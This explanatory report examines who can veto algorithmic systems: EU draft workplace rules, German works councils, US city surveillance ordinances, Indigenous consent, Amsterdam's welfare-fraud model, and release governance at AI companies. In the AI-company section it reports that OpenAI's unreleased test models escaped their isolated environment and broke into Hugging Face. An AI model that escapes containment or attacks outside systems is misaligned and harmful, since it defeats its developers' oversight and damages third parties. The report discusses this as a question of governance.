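As of 9 December 2026, the Act was a leaked draft that the Commission could still change before it was due to present it on 15 December. Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) reports that the draft would ban algorithms from firing workers, along with practices such as tracking their emotions. It would also let unions request reviews of flawed systems and provide compensation for harm.

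A draft EU law would ban employers from using AI on brain data to assess workers' cognitive abilities or monitor their mental state, with possible exceptions such as tracking fatigue in high-risk jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*). Governments would also have to keep algorithmic management proportionate and consult unions and employers' groups while doing so.

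A union's right to request a review could matter a good deal, but mainly if the employer has to switch the system off during the review. The bans are stronger, but legislators would decide what to ban, and workers in a particular company could not veto anything else. After the Commission presents its proposal, the European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on it.

### What happens when employers consult workers

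Much of the evidence on worker influence concerns consultation, so it is of little use for judging whether a veto adds anything. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports the most relevant experiment, which took place in three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and works council representatives saw a simulation of how different design features of an algorithmic management system affected the firm's productivity and the quality of workers' jobs. They then discussed which design to adopt.

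The participants agreed on designs that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve jobs. Aloisi and De Stefano's article makes a stronger claim, that consultation in the experiment "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". Milanez reports only what the participants believed about a simulated system, and nobody measured production on a real factory floor. Milanez calls for further studies with more participants, in other industries and countries.

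The German setting also makes the result hard to interpret. Managers there know that a works council can hold up a monitoring system, so they may take consultation more seriously than managers elsewhere would. For the same reason, studies of German co-determination in general can't separate the effect of listening to workers from the effect of giving them authority.

In a larger OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers, 63% of firms said they consulted workers about algorithmic management. But they mostly consulted other managers, according to TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD. TUAC also cites evidence from the Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm to workers who have substantial influence over company decisions. That supports giving workers real influence, though firms that share power may also treat their staff better in other ways.

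### Delay and cost

Employers' lawyers complain that the German veto covers too much. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, says that 80% of IT applications can reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour, and warns that German companies could fall behind foreign competitors. The law firm Luther accuses some works councils of obstruction and of exercising their rights "solely for the sake of co-determination". CMS adds that the label "artificial intelligence" often makes councils defensive about quite helpful functions.

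These objections have some force. In the call-centre example, a company that was certain to win still lost €190,000, and would have lost the same amount if the software were harmless. The capacity to monitor is also a poor test of harm, because it covers a tool that summarises documents but not a fraud model that could ruin the people it scores.

The law already limits obstruction, because an employer can take a dispute to the conciliation board without the council's permission. The two sides can also set up a standing board in advance, so they don't have to choose a chair each time. The CHRO Association advises employers to form a permanent joint committee on AI with the works council that meets regularly, even when nobody is proposing a new system. *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, describes the main elements of a works agreement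 on AI. A general agreement of this kind could approve low-risk tools in advance and require separate negotiations only for software that scores people, which would remove a lot of the delay.

The union IG Metall's simpler answer is to rule out the monitoring of performance and behaviour from the start. In the union's experience, monitoring is what employees fear most about working with a "robot colleague". An employer who only wants help with writing minutes gives up very little by promising this. But in an October 2026 survey of small and medium-sized EU companies that Aloisi and De Stefano cite, 36% named performance monitoring as a current use of AI or algorithmic management. For those companies, the promise would defeat much of the software's purpose, so they will have to negotiate over it, as the German law intends.

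## Vetoes held by communities and public bodies

When a public body uses a system on benefit applicants, drivers or residents, they have no works council to negotiate for them. In some US cities, police need the elected council's approval for surveillance technology, which an advisory board reviews first. The United Nations expects governments to seek Indigenous peoples' consent to decisions that affect them. Cities and researchers have also created or proposed standing citizens' councils, one of which objected to Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model.

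| Arrangement | Who decides | At which point | Does the decision bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance ordinances | An elected council, advised by a privacy board | Before use, then at yearly reviews | The council's vote does, but the board's doesn't |
| Free, prior and informed consent | An Indigenous people, through its own institutions | Before a government adopts a measure or approves a project | Disputed internationally, but yes under some national laws |
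| People's councils (proposed) | Everyone affected, in an assembly | When a system makes decisions about people | Not specified |
| Montréal's "right to AI" (proposed) | Residents, through standing groups | Set gates throughout a system's life | Meant to, although the groups can only recommend a pause |
| Amsterdam's former Participation Council | The city, advised by benefit recipients and their advocates | During development | No |

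### Surveillance ordinances in San Diego and Oakland

About ten years ago, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, which were meant to provide data on traffic and parking. The police took well over a year to realise that 3,000 streetlights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by the campaign group PANA. In 2018 they started using the footage to investigate crimes. After protests about privacy, the whole system stopped operating in 2020.

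The city council then passed an ordinance to control such technology. Wray (2022), in *San Diego’s surveillance tech ordinance receives approval*, and Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) describe the procedure, which for the police works roughly like this:

1. The police write a policy on how they will use the technology and present it at community meetings for the districts concerned.
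2. They write an impact report that draws on residents' comments.
3. The Privacy Advisory Board reviews both documents and makes a recommendation.
4. The city council votes.
5. The city reviews every approved technology each year.

The police therefore write the evidence on which everyone else relies, and the board can only advise.

In 2023 the San Diego police asked for new streetlight cameras with automated licence-plate readers, which record passing vehicles in a searchable database. The members of the city's Privacy Advisory Board who were at the meeting voted unanimously to recommend rejection (OB Rag, *San Diego’s Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights*, 2023). Two members who had drafted an opinion in favour were absent. According to a draft of the board's memo, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, the police had left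 out critical information that the ordinance requires. The city still installed 500 cameras, with plate readers from the company Flock.

The board objected again in November 2025, when it recommended approving the readers only if the police made certain changes to their annual report on the readers (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025)). The following April it unanimously rejected the readers' continued use until the police had fully addressed its recommendations. Around June, a majority of the city council voted to continue the contract anyway.

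In November 2026 the council changed its mind and voted 7–0 to end the use of Flock, with two members absent. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026) calls this a "stunning turnaround". Campaigners had more support than in 2020 because many residents feared the cameras would help the Trump administration's immigration crackdown, and because opposition to Flock was growing nationally. By noon the next day, the police had lost access, except for two administrators who were winding the system down. Data that the police hadn't saved as evidence will be deleted.

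The council's veto was fast and effective once most members wanted to use it, but the board had first advised against the readers more than three years earlier. The mayor could also have vetoed the council's decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*).

### How often proposals are refused

San Diego's board rarely recommends refusal. In April, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026) considered 54 police technologies and accepted 53 of them in a single vote, expecting the police to carry out its written recommendations. It rejected only the plate readers, a refusal rate of about 2%. The review may still have some influence, because departments may drop or soften proposals that they expect to fail. But the board can't have debated each of the 53 technologies for long if it approved them all at once.

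Part of the problem is the workload, because the ordinance also covers technology that the city already had. Nothing had completed the process by July 2023, when the council gave itself three more years to review over 300 items (Wray, 2023, *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*). In 2024 the council exempted tools such as databases and security cameras from public review. By July 2026, 24 technologies across about 11 departments remained on the list, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). The exemptions presumably account for some of that reduction.

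A board also can't review what it doesn't know about. Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) reports that nobody had told the board about the police department's contract for another product, Flock Nova. The board's chair, Tim Blood, asked the mayor and the city attorney for a more formal role.

A similar commission in Oakland improved a proposal from the city's public works department, which wanted cameras with plate readers to catch people who dump rubbish illegally. According to Cities Today, the commission recommended approving the cameras only at dumping hotspots, with a limit on how long the city could keep the data. Only officers who enforce the dumping rules could see the data, not the police. A similar limit on access would have prevented the change of use that caused the trouble with San Diego's streetlights.

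The commission could not settle the larger argument over Flock. In December 2025, Oakland's city council approved a $2.25 million Flock contract 7–1, covering nearly 300 cameras. Eight months later the city still hadn't signed it, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026).

### Cancelled and renewed camera contracts

San Diego appears to be the largest US city to have shut off its network of plate readers. Albany, a small city near Oakland, rejected a new contract in September 2026, also partly because of fears about immigration enforcement. Aleksey (2026) reports in *Flock is out* that the contract, with Motorola, would have reduced the number of cameras.

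Other elected bodies have kept their Flock contracts. Alameda County's supervisors voted 3 to 2 in mid-2026 to extend theirs, despite a debate about data security (KTVU, *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension*, 2026). In August, Oklahoma City's council renewed its contract despite widespread opposition from residents, but imposed new oversight on the company for the first time (Smothers, *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*, 2026).

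In Albany, the old contract was due to end that same week, so, as with a sunset clause, supporters of the cameras needed a majority to keep them. San Francisco will face the same choice in February 2027, when its Flock contract comes up for renewal (KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026)).

Switching cameras off has drawbacks too. San Diego's first streetlight system helped the police investigate a deadly shooting at a restaurant. It also recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a man who was running away, and prosecutors later used the footage to convict the deputy. A privacy board with a binding veto would have to weigh such cases without hearing from the people who would benefit from future convictions, because no one can identify them yet.

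### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim in international law than a city's residents do. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Under Article 19, before a government adopts a law or administrative measure that may affect Indigenous peoples, it must consult them in good faith, through their own representative institutions, "in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent". Article 32 sets a similar duty before a government approves any project affecting their lands, territories or other resources, with mining and water projects as the main examples.

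"Free" means without pressure, "prior" means before the decision, and "informed" means that people know what they are agreeing to. The meaning of "in order to obtain" is disputed. It could mean that a government only has to try sincerely to get consent, or that it may not proceed without consent.

The first reading has some support in the text, because article 10 is firmer and forbids removing people from their land without their consent. The United States, which had voted against the declaration, endorsed it in 2010 but said it understood the phrase to require meaningful consultation, not necessarily agreement. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, took a position between the two in 2009. He wrote that article 19 gives no general veto, but that the more a measure would affect a people's life or territory, the stronger the presumption that it needs their consent.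 He thought this presumption could in some cases become a prohibition on acting without consent.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had reached a similar view in 2007, in a case the Saramaka people brought against Suriname. The court required consent as well as consultation for large development projects with a major impact on Saramaka territory.

Anaya's sliding scale would suit AI systems fairly well. An agency that uses a model to sort its mail could consult and then decide, but one that wants to score Indigenous families for child-welfare investigations would need their agreement. However, the agency would probably judge for itself how serious the effects were, so the scale would work better if an independent body did this instead.

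The declaration isn't a binding treaty, so its practical force depends largely on national law. The Philippines had gone further ten years earlier. Its Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997 bars government agencies from granting licences or leases on ancestral land without the written consent of the community concerned. Communities also have the right to stop or suspend a project that has skipped the consent process. This is close to a true veto, and communities can use it before a company has a licence to defend.

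### Data and languages

A machine learning project can use a people's language, images or health records without touching their land. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) for such cases. The alliance wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data easier to share by making it findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. "Authority to control" means that the people whom the data describes should govern its use, including by refusing it.

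This principle gives the veto to the group rather than to individuals. Each speaker of a small language can consent to their own recording, but a model trained on thousands of recordings affects everyone who speaks the language. The CARE principles have no enforcement mechanism of their own, so communities can enforce them most easily when they hold the data themselves.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, can veto uses of the speech data it collected. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech-recognition software. It decides who else may use them under a licence that treats it as their guardian, not their owner, and it has turned down companies that wanted to buy them.

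This is a real veto over training data, but it covers only Te Hiku's copy. OpenAI's paper on Whisper, the speech model it released in 2022, lists about 1,400 hours of Māori audio among training data collected from the internet, more than four times what Te Hiku had gathered. A community needs help from the law to stop companies that collect its recordings without asking.

### People's councils and the Montréal proposals

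Most people affected by an algorithm lack the long-standing institutions that Indigenous peoples have. *People's Councils for Ethical Machine Learning* (McQuillan, 2018) proposes that they create their own. People seriously affected by automated decisions would meet face to face in assemblies where everyone has an equal say. Councils working on similar subjects, such as education or social care, would form regional councils by sending deputies, whom they could recall.

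McQuillan argues that machine learning treats people as targets, seen from above through patterns in data, and gives them no chance to answer. In his view, calculation can't resolve trade-offs between definitions of fairness, so the people affected should discuss them. He calls the proposal "speculative" and offers two historical precedents. Users of mental health services formed patients' councils, which helped get their accounts heard alongside those of psychiatrists. In 1976, shop-floor workers at the British arms manufacturer Lucas Aerospace drew up a plan to make socially useful products, including heat pumps and wind turbines, instead of weapons.

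The second precedent is also a warning, because the managers rejected the plan. The workers had good ideas, many of which are now mainstream technology, but they couldn't stop the company from ignoring them. McQuillan wants councils to contest and refuse machine decisions, but he doesn't explain what would oblige an agency to respect a refusal.

Work in Montréal is more specific about procedure. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) sets out a "right to AI" for systems that cities use in planning public space, such as models that score streets for safety. Participation would mean "decision authority at defined gates" rather than comments on a finished product. If someone documents harm or misuse, the city could have to pause, revise or decommission the system. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI*, places checkpoints at five stages, from framing the problem to maintaining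 the system.

The main institution is a "deliberative cell", a standing group of participants that keeps a public record of which values a model can reasonably measure and which remain in dispute. But under Mushkani's definition, a cell can only "recommend" a pause, revision or recommissioning. To turn this power into a veto, the city would have to promise that a recommended pause will take effect automatically.

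Two projects with Montréal residents support the approach, though neither tested a veto. In one, researchers interviewed 28 residents about what makes a street inclusive, grouped more than 600 of their descriptions into four criteria, and trained a model to predict how different groups would rate street images. Residents agreed more about easily visible features than about inclusivity. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but other disagreements remained.

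In the other, the researchers adjusted an image generator using the preferences of people from 30 community organisations, then asked residents to compare its pictures with those of the original model. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the adjusted model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. A city that left out the neutral answers could announce that 70% preferred the adjusted model, although only a third of all judgements favoured it. Mushkani treats neutral answers as evidence that the pictures don't settle the question. Such answers are a good reason not to claim public support, though they aren't vetoes.

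### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted people affected by its welfare AI project, who told the city to stop, but it went ahead. Caseworkers there read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

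In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would eventually take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. It also had good reason to be careful, because a government algorithm had contributed to a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

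The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model that shows how each fact affects the score. The model would flag applications scoring above 0.56 for further investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check the flag, another would investigate and a third would make the decision.

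The model was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". According to Lighthouse Reports, the city admitted that its staff had applied this label subjectively, so the model could learn their prejudices as well as their skill.

The city also had to define fairness. Lighthouse Reports published results for the first version of the model, from data in which roughly half the applications deserved investigation:

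| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who didn't merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of the group's flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but the last showed that a flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That was a reasonable goal, but the applicants might have wanted to make the choice themselves.

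### The Participation Council's objections

City staff presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, one of its members, told reporters. The council remained unconvinced after two more meetings.

In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

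Low fraud rates strengthen the objection about proportionality. Lighthouse Reports found that the old process flagged about 7% of people. If only 3% of applications are fraudulent, at least four in seven of the people flagged committed no fraud, however skilled the caseworkers are, though some of them will have made honest mistakes worth correcting. A better model could flag fewer people, but it would still have to score everyone to find a small minority.

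In response to the council, the developers removed age and other variables that might have caused discrimination, and reduced the number of variables overall. But they treated its request to stop the project as a list of improvements to make. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city continued with it.

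### The pilot and its end

In May 2022 the developers tested the model on about a year's worth of recent applications, without affecting the applicants. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers also checked the caseworkers, which cities rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

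To correct the model, the developers gave less weight in training to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had deserved investigation, and more weight to those in which a non-Western applicant had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap grew.

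The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months in 2023. (Accounts of the starting date vary from April to June.) The model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

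More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, so the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low, which would explain the extra flags. The cut-off would have been easy to raise. Nobody has offered an equally good explanation for the reversed bias.

The city's own account is more favorable to the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. That may be a fair description of the bias analysis, because the pilot was small. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. The standard deviation of the difference would be about 1.6 points, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction,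 about 8% of the time. A longer pilot could have settled the matter, but it would have exposed more people to a model that might discriminate against them.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had long thought the project was a bad idea, and in early November 2023 he recommended ending it. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped it because the city couldn't be certain that it had prevented discrimination. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing. The elected city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

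The city had already abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, after an evaluation found that the system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam (2024)). The decision doesn't mention Smart Check. A successor followed a year later under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The city's executive appoints its six to twelve members and must consider their advice if it arrives within six weeks, with one possible extension of four weeks. Like the old council, the new body can't block anything. Members of the old council can't join, and the stated reason is to give other people a turn.

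### What a binding veto would have changed

If the Participation Council had held an open veto, Smart Check would have ended in March 2022, before the first bias test. The city would have saved what it spent after that, and nearly 1,600 applicants would have avoided a model that turned out to be no better than caseworkers. In hindsight, this would not have been a wrongful block. But the council couldn't have known how the pilot would go, and its objections to this use of personal data applied however well the model worked. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved the project.

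A veto restricted to listed grounds would have made much less difference. Suppose the council could block the model only if the gap in wrongful flags exceeded an agreed limit. The first version would have failed in May 2022. The corrected version would have passed, and the pilot would have gone ahead until the new gaps stopped it in 2023. That is roughly what happened without a veto, because the developers already knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias.

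A binding rule would have been more reliable in that case. Amsterdam stopped because its officials measured the bias and published the results, and a politician was willing to act on them. The recipients had no guarantee that any of this would happen.

A veto with an override might have been the best of the three. City council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, after years of work, and council member Elisabeth IJmker felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. If the power to override the recipients' refusal had belonged only to elected members, officials would have had to bring the matter to them a year earlier, and members could have debated whether the city should profile welfare applicants at all.

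Like the city's decision to stop, any of these vetoes would have left the caseworkers in charge, with their own bias against women and Dutch people. That troubles Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model. An open veto in March 2022 might also have prevented the city from measuring the caseworkers' bias, which it did while testing the model. The measurement hasn't helped much so far, because the city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on that bias.

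Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of recipients. De Zwart suggested a different algorithm that would look for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. The Participation Council could have proposed that without a veto, but a veto would have given it bargaining power.

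## Who can stop a release at an AI company

Amsterdam could end Smart Check because the city had built the model itself. A city that buys access to a language model can refuse to use it, but only the developer can decide not to release it. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives normally make that decision, and a few boards and committees have some power to overrule them.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can stop | Halts on public record |
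|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Nothing, because it only makes recommendations | None |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | Any release, on safety or security grounds | Two formal requests for a delay |
| Anthropic's board | A trust elects the majority, and the founders control the election of the rest | Any release | None known |
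| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Nothing directly, but it can replace most of the board | None known |
| Google DeepMind's review councils | Google's management | Plans for handling models with dangerous capabilities | None known |

### OpenAI's two committees

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, sets out the steps before a release:

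1. Staff test the model and report on what it can do.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews the report and any planned safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose further safeguards.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
4. The board may reverse that decision.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so the group is only consulted, however expert its members are.

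OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, has much more power. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments, including that the committee would keep its powers.

The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do this even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release, so its power is close to an open veto on matters of safety and security. OpenAI also promised the committee a contractual "effective approval right" over the company's actions in those areas. When the company's directors decide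 on safety and security, they must disregard shareholders' profits and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, but most of the nonprofit's other directors are. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, lists eleven people on the nonprofit's board. All but Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, also sit on the company's board. If the whole nonprofit board voted on a disputed release, nine of the eleven votes would come from directors of the company proposing it.

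The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks OpenAI's commitments, quotes Kolter's court testimony from May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter also said that the committee's requests for more data had caused other delays, and that the company had never pushed back. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee. The testimony also doesn't show what would happen if the company resisted.

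OpenAI has held back models since then. In August 2026 it paused parts of its work on a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. In late September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither article attributes these decisions to the committee, so they may have been ordinary management decisions.

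A veto over releases can also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, so it might have been able to stop the tests. However, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes, and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

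### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company first sold shares to the public, describes a structure the company calls "novel". The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board and can remove the directors it elects. A company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Outside investors therefore can't outvote the founders on those matters, even by voting together.

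Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, whose backgrounds include AI safety, national security and public policy. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust is meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company so that they can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

The trust can't order a halt itself. It would have to persuade the directors it elected to vote for one, or replace them with directors who would. Even that might not have worked in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's directors could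 not have stopped a release that the other three supported.

The trust may also be easier to overrule than it looks. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The agreement that governs the trust isn't public.

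A release would normally be decided before it reached the trust. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, but didn't need the trust's consent.

Neither Anthropic's board nor its trust is publicly known to have stopped a release. The company held back the first version of Claude in 2022, partly to do more safety testing, but its leaders made that choice before the trust existed.

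### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has no outside trustees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff draw up a response plan when tests suggest that a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. They then submit the plan to a corporate body for approval. The framework names three possible bodies: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

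DeepMind executives have led both of its councils. Co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired the other. They may well know more about the models than an outside committee, but they work for the company whose releases they judge. Google doesn't appear to have disclosed a case in which a council stopped a release.

DeepMind once wanted more independence than this. Its leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

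### Acting for humanity

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust are supposed to act for people outside the company, but those people don't choose the members and can't remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice explains in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Only voters in Delaware, which has about a million residents, can vote her out.

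The attorneys general can't halt a release under these agreements either. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes in control of the company. A San Francisco court would settle disputes under the memorandum. The memorandum applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so a user harmed by a model would have to sue under some other law.

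As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce that balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that pressure to deliver profits will test Anthropic's commitment. The people affected have no vote if Anthropic doesn't keep it.

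The release rules also don't cover many ordinary harms. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A capability is tracked only if its potential harm is severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo, among other criteria. A language model could cost a family its rent money by leaving an applicant's reason for filing a form late out of a summary, but this wouldn't meet any of the thresholds. The committee could still intervene if it considered the fault a safety issue, but the applicants couldn't force it to. They would have a better chance of persuading their city to refuse the update.

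### Asking the public what models should value

Developers have given the public more say over a model's values than over its release. For *Collective Constitutional AI* in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution" for a chatbot. They roughly matched the US population in age, sex, income and region. Participants could propose rules or vote on one another's, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

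The researchers sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns. To favour statements that every group supported, they scored each statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 20% of another agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If 65% of both groups agree, the score is 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42, although average support rises only from 55% to 65%. A group that strongly opposes a principle can therefore keep it out, which is quite close to a veto.

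Anthropic then trained a model on the public's constitution. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit the principles, and was then trained further using an AI judge's comparisons of pairs of new answers. The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own, and put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's constitution and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

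That result is encouraging, but it came from an experiment, and Anthropic didn't adopt the public's constitution for its product. It did add one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3 in 2024.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise for its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked answers to difficult prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and looked at where the two rankings differed. In August 2025 it reported that participants mostly agreed with the document, and it adopted some changes in response to the disagreements. It rejected a change that would have allowed more tailored political content, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.

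OpenAI may have been right to reject that change, since a majority of 1,000 people shouldn't necessarily be able to loosen a rule that protects everyone else. But participants also had no way to block a rule that OpenAI wanted. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) places such efforts on the second of four levels of participation, where the company largely controls how the model behaves and the public's influence depends on how much of its input the company uses.

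Newer exercises have consulted more people but given them no more power. In December 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask roughly 81,000 of its users what they wanted from AI. The following month it published a new constitution written by its own staff, with feedback from outside experts. Anthropic has since invited the public to send in its hardest questions about AI, and promised to show its work as it addresses them. The company can still release a model without answering these questions, though it may be embarrassed if it leaves them unanswered.

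### What employees can refuse

Employees can stop a project more easily than the public can, because they know about it early and the company needs their work. OpenAI lets its employees ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and they can report suspected breaches of the framework. They have no right to block a release, but the September delay suggests that researchers' warnings can be enough to delay one.

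The best-known successful employee protest was at Google in 2018, when thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Management could reverse that policy without the employees' consent, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

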